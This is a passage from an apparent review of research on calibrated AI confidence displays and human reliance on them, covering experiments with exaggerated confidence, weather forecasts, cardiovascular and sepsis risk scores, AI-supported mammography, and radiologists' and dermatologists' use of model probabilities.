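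Mistrust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made its confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.9 cents on questions of that kind and by 0.5 cents on the other kind.

As in the study by Fregosi and colleagues, "calibrated" has an unusual meaning here. The consistent AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. Its confidence averaged about 57%, so it was underconfident by 13 points. But answers with confidence above 55% were always right, and people learned to use this well enough that 92% of their judgements were correct. The confident errors broke this pattern, which is probably why they did so much harm. The experiment shows what happens when a reliable signal suddenly fails, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a steady bias in confidence.

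### Deliberate exaggeration

If people give advice too little weight, a display that overstates the advice's confidence could improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks with two possible answers each: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. The average answer of earlier participants stood in for an AI's advice. It was right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

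They went about it in three steps:

1. They recorded how people responded to the unaltered advice. Participants moved a pointer on a scale between the two answers, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could move the pointer again.
2. They trained two small neural networks on several thousand of these responses. One predicts whether a person will move the pointer at all, which people did in about half the cases, and the other predicts how far.
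3. They searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the most accurate final answers, and then tried it on new participants.

If the advice has log-odds $A$, the altered display is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the confidence unchanged, while $\alpha = \beta = 1$ raises 60% to 80% and 80% to 92%. The recommended answer always stays the same. In the experiments, new participants gave better final answers with the altered advice than with the original.

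This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose participants did worse with an overconfident model. The results probably differ because the two groups had different amounts to gain from following the advice more. The unaltered advice raised the accuracy of Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants from 64–73% to 74–77%. Always copying the advice would have given them about 80%, so a push towards it was likely to help. In the city experiment of Li and colleagues, people with matching confidence were already about 77% correct with a model that was right only 70% of the time, so copying it more could only lower their accuracy towards 70%.

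The benefit therefore depends on the advice being better than the person's own judgment, and on the person underusing it. A display tuned to average users may mislead users who outperform the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues also counted greater confidence in the final answer as part of better performance, but an expert who becomes surer of an answer may stop looking for mistakes.

The method may also stop working when users get feedback. Participants knew the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned which answers were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the study didn't look at effects over time, so they consider their own results compatible with it. In *Learning to Trust*, people who saw outcomes learned to discount an overconfident scale within 50 rounds, which would remove the advantage of exaggerating. If some of the exaggerated answers were wrong, users might also lose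 trust in the correct ones.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also raise an ethical objection to their own method. They agree that their display can mislead the user and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues worry that companies with an interest in the outcome could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may help in simple settings, but think it is too risky where errors are serious and users can't see the mismatch.

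Another approach is to calibrate people's confidence in themselves, since they also misjudge their own chance of being right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ways of doing this in *Are You Really Sure?*. It improved the joint performance of people and AI and made people's reliance on the AI more rational in some respects, without misstating anything about the model. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If it does, an overconfident model could make its users overconfident too.

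### Reconciling the results

| Experiment | What differed between the displays | Outcomes during the measured decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average level, by 10 points | None | About 5 points less gain |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Level, raised to suit typical users | None | Better final answers |
| Nizri and colleagues | Level, by 6 to 9 points on average | After each case | No detectable change in trust or correlation |
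| *Learning to Trust* | Level, by almost 19 points, or direction | After each case | Full correction for level, partial for direction |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Direction, case by case | None reported | 18 points less gain |
| Li and Steyvers | Discrimination | After each case | Up to 11 points more accuracy |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Direction, for a few questions | After each case | Lasting caution |

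The largest losses came from confidence that was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, or that failed to distinguish between them. Raising or lowering confidence overall had a smaller effect, which depended on whether the displayed values crossed the point where following the model becomes worthwhile. In the city task, that point was about 65%, in the middle of the range, so a ten-point shift in either direction made a difference. If the model had been right 95% of the time, showing 85% would have given most people no reason to reject its advice.

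The size of a calibration error also affects how easily people can learn about it from outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, people overcame an AI's overconfidence of almost 19 points, nearly twice the error that people failed to overcome in the city task. They had 50 outcomes to learn from, compared with 10 in the city task, and the AI's wrong answers clustered around 50% confidence, where they were easy to spot. A steady error of a few points on a model with ordinary discrimination is much harder to notice, because each outcome gives little information about it.

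The error also has to stay the same for long enough that people can learn to correct for it. Participants in *Learning to Trust* could correct for overconfidence because every answer followed the same scale. In the betting game, the scale changed for five questions and then changed back, and people kept applying what they had learned after it stopped being true. A model that is well calibrated on most inputs but badly overconfident on one unfamiliar kind might have a similar effect, with users trusting it either too much on the unfamiliar inputs or too little on all the others.

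## Evidence from weather forecasting and medicine in practice

Online experiments can isolate the effect of displaying confidence, but most test lay people with little at stake. Studies of forecasters and doctors can show whether a score stays calibrated across sites and over years, what happens when a hospital acts on it, and whether trained people use it differently from lay people. These studies are less controlled, because a hospital that introduces a score often changes its routine at the same time.

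### Why rain forecasts are calibrated

The US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts in 1965. Its forecasters choose the probability themselves after consulting computer-generated statistical forecasts and other information. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can give such probabilities reliably. In meteorology, "reliable" means calibrated.

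Weather forecasters can learn to give calibrated probabilities because they find out within about a day whether it rained, and similar weather keeps coming back. Every forecast has an outcome to check it against, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A forecaster who says "30%" on 40 days a year makes 400 such forecasts in ten years, enough to estimate the frequency of rain on those days with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

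Most classifiers lack at least one of these conditions. A cancer missed at screening may take two years to appear. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most of the chest conditions radiologists look for have no definitive test, and that doctors order the tests that do exist only for some patients. Treatment can also prevent the event that a model predicted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

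Heart surgery is closer to weather forecasting, because hospitals usually learn within weeks whether a patient survived the operation. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores for these operations, the established scores gained that status partly through attention to calibration. Their developers maintain calibration by periodically re-estimating or recalibrating the models.

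### How medical risk scores lose calibration

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect on treatment with two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked people slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUC 0.776 compared with 0.771), but it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated.

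| Model | AUC | Men selected for treatment per 1,000, at a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2-2011 | 0.771 | 110 |
| NICE Framingham | 0.776 | 206 |

NICE Framingham selects 206 men in 1,000, but QRISK2, the calibrated model, puts only 110 above the 20% threshold. At least 96 of the 206 therefore have a risk below 20% according to QRISK2. By the threshold rule from decision analysis, treating those men does more harm than good on average.

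Van Calster and colleagues give several reasons why a model can be calibrated in one hospital and not in another. University hospitals may see more patients with the disease than regional ones, and the model's inputs usually explain only part of that difference. Laboratories use different test kits, and two doctors may measure the same tumour differently on ultrasound. Patients and treatments also change over time. In the last decade, for example, European fertility clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos at once, which can miscalibrate a model that predicts the chance of a live birth. Overfitting also worsens calibration, as it does in image classifiers.

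A difference in how common the disease is doesn't always predict the direction of the error. For example, a model for blocked coronary arteries was developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain, of whom 31% had the disease. It overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, where 44% of 4,888 patients had the disease, although one might expect the higher rate to produce an underestimate. The calibration intercept was −1.04, which means the predicted odds were on average about 2.8 times too high. Correcting for this alone would turn a predicted 70% into 45%. The predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, where 1 is ideal.

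Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration, but a hospital needs many outcomes to do this or even to check whether it is necessary. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For a condition that affects 4% of patients, getting 200 events means following about 5,000 people. Few researchers have checked models after hospitals began using them, according to *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*.

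### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used the same coefficients everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

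In 2021, Andrew Wong and others published an external validation of the sepsis model, testing it on patients from outside its development. That study and several later ones found poor discrimination and calibration, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes them often suspects an infection already, so a warning at that point adds little. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

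Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. For each system, they found the score that would flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset:

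| Health system | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one in all four systems, but its score is not a percentage chance of sepsis. At Emory, only 25% of visits in which the score reached 37 or more involved sepsis. One reason may be that the model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so each patient has many chances to briefly reach a high score. Results for the same score also differed between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer.

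A hospital can choose its own cut-off from past records, but the false alarms would remain. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged visits did not involve sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Recalibration can't reduce the false alarms without making the hospital miss more cases.

Even measuring the model's accuracy is harder than checking a rain forecast. Under the criteria Wong and colleagues used, a visit counts as sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so the model may influence the labels used to judge it. Wong and colleagues consider this a limited problem in their study, because the old version had also triggered alerts and the recorded rate of sepsis hardly changed after the new one replaced it. They did not examine whether the new version saved lives.

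### Breast screening, where a ranking was enough

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 to 10.

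| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim, but did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

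Transpara's score was a ranking rather than a probability. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that Transpara computes a raw score from 0 to 98 and converts it so that each of ten levels contains roughly 10% of examinations. The paper calls this "calibrated", referring to the size of the groups rather than how often they contain cancer. A score of 10 means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth. If exactly a tenth of the examinations get a second reader, radiologists do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

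A ranking is easier to maintain than a probability. If a new X-ray machine raises all the raw scores, more examinations will reach level 10. The clinic can notice this within weeks by counting them, without waiting to see who develops cancer, and then move the cut-off. It still needs outcomes to tell whether the ranking itself has become worse.

Other uses of the same system would need true probabilities. A clinic that wanted to leave some women's mammograms unread would have to know how many cancers it would miss. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* gives the cancer rates that Transpara's maker expects in three risk categories: 0.25 per 1,000 examinations at low risk, 4 at intermediate risk and 167 at elevated risk. The elevated category starts at a raw score of 75, so a reader who mistook that score for a percentage would overestimate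 the risk several times over. The low-risk figure is also hard to check. By the earlier formula for the number of labels, a clinic would need about 32,000 low-risk examinations to notice that the true rate was 0.5 per 1,000 instead of 0.25.

The trial tested the triage, the marks and the visible score together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The equal specificity is some evidence that radiologists didn't treat high scores as near-proof of cancer, since that would have led them to recall more healthy women.

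### Dermatologists and class probabilities

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, studied displayed probabilities more directly. They asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Participants diagnosed each picture first alone and then with help from a neural network that was right about 80% of the time.

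Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It didn't improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant. That probability may help a doctor decide on a biopsy, but three of the seven diagnoses were malignant, so even a high value didn't show which of the three it was.

Participants also responded to the size of the probabilities. When they disagreed with the network, they changed their diagnosis more often if it gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. They usually kept a diagnosis that the network ranked second or third. This agrees with the lay experiments in which each person saw a wide range of confidence. But no group saw the top diagnosis without its probability, and the gap may also be larger for pictures where the network's answer is easiest to recognise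 as correct.

Tschandl and colleagues also inferred participants' own confidence from how quickly they answered. Participants changed 15% of their confident diagnoses and 38% of their unsure ones. The most experienced group gained 13 percentage points on cases where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident.

In a further test, Tschandl and colleagues swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis got the highest one whenever the network had been right. The 155 participants had a median gain of 9.5 points with the ordinary probabilities and a median loss of 6.3 points with the swapped ones. The swap affected participants at every level of experience, so medical training doesn't reliably protect people from being misled when a wrong diagnosis is given a high probability. The swap was much more severe than ordinary miscalibration, since it destroyed the network's accuracy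 as well as the meaning of its probabilities.

### Radiologists who saw a more accurate model's probabilities

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight professionals give to a displayed probability. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from real patients. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend follow-up. In some rounds they also saw a model's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average judgement of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

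The model ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did. Showing radiologists the model's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to those probabilities, but on average neither their estimates nor their decisions improved. Access to clinical history, which the model did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the scale. A radiologist who correctly combined the model's prediction with their own assessment would gain from an uncertain prediction or, at worst, lose nothing.

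To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\ln \Lambda + d\,\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

where $h$ is the radiologist's probability before seeing the model's, $p$ is the probability afterwards, and $\Lambda$ is the strength of the model's evidence. A $\Lambda$ of 10 means that the model gives such a value ten times as often to patients with the condition as to patients without it. An ideal reader has $b = d = 1$ and calculates $\Lambda$ allowing for what they already know from the X-ray. The radiologists had a $b$ of 0.26 and a $d$ of 0.88, and the best-fitting version of the equation was one in which they made no such allowance.

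Both mistakes can be illustrated with numbers:

- **Too little weight.** A radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the model adds independent evidence with a $\Lambda$ of 10. The correct new probability is 71%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at 35%.
- **Counting the same evidence twice.** A condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 30%. The model outputs 30% because of the same shadow, so the estimate should stay where it is. The radiologist treats the 30% as fresh evidence, because it is above the usual 10%, and goes up to 40%.

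The second mistake, double counting, explains why uncertain predictions did harm, since giving the model too little weight would only have reduced its benefit. Better calibration wouldn't prevent double counting, because the model's 30% in the example is already perfectly calibrated.

The low weight is harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the model's numbers meant. If the displayed probabilities were too cautious, a radiologist who took them at face value would seem to underweight them. The experiment didn't vary how well the displayed probabilities were calibrated, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

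Two findings suggest that the results apply to ordinary work, even though the cases were old and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would leave most cases to either the model or a radiologist alone, and would rarely show the model's prediction to the radiologist.

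### Whether clinicians go by the number or by the tool's reputation

The radiologists in this experiment used the model's probabilities, but gave them about a quarter of the weight they deserved. The model's reputation alone doesn't explain this. The radiologists had read that an earlier version matched or surpassed board-certified radiologists and had studied 50 examples of its output, and only 16% later called it inaccurate. If they had relied only on reputation, most would have adopted the probabilities almost unchanged. Rechkemmer and Yin varied a tool's stated accuracy with lay people, but neither this study nor the one on skin lesions did, so reputation may still have influenced how much weight the probabilities got.

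Other professionals came closer to ignoring the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a web experiment with dermatologists. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 10% of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 14% of 569 cases. So in these disagreements, they were no more likely to accept good advice than bad advice. The paper notes that they relied on the AI less than lay people had in a similar experiment on paintings, and suggests expertise, higher stakes and lower trust as possible reasons.

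Training seems to help people notice wrong estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents judged breast images shown with risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The odds that an advanced resident would go along with a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those for a beginner (95% interval 0.03 to 0.30), though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few readers. If beginners followed half of the wrong estimates, for example, advanced residents would follow about 8%. But experts can miss errors too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model that displayed its uncertainty, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

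Clinicians also need to know how accurate their own judgments are. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses data from the chest X-ray experiment. Among radiologists who were equally accurate alone, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier rule for when to switch, which people can apply only if they know their own chance of being right.

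Displaying a model's prediction as a likelihood ratio, the $\Lambda$ in the equation above, might make it easier for clinicians to combine with their own estimate, because the ratio shows how far to move from that estimate. UCSF's clinical trial *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* compares this display with the usual predicted probability, and half of the predictions in the trial are deliberately misleading. A likelihood ratio could correct the tendency to give a model too little weight. It would not by itself stop clinicians from counting the same shadow twice, because the right ratio depends on what they have already seen.
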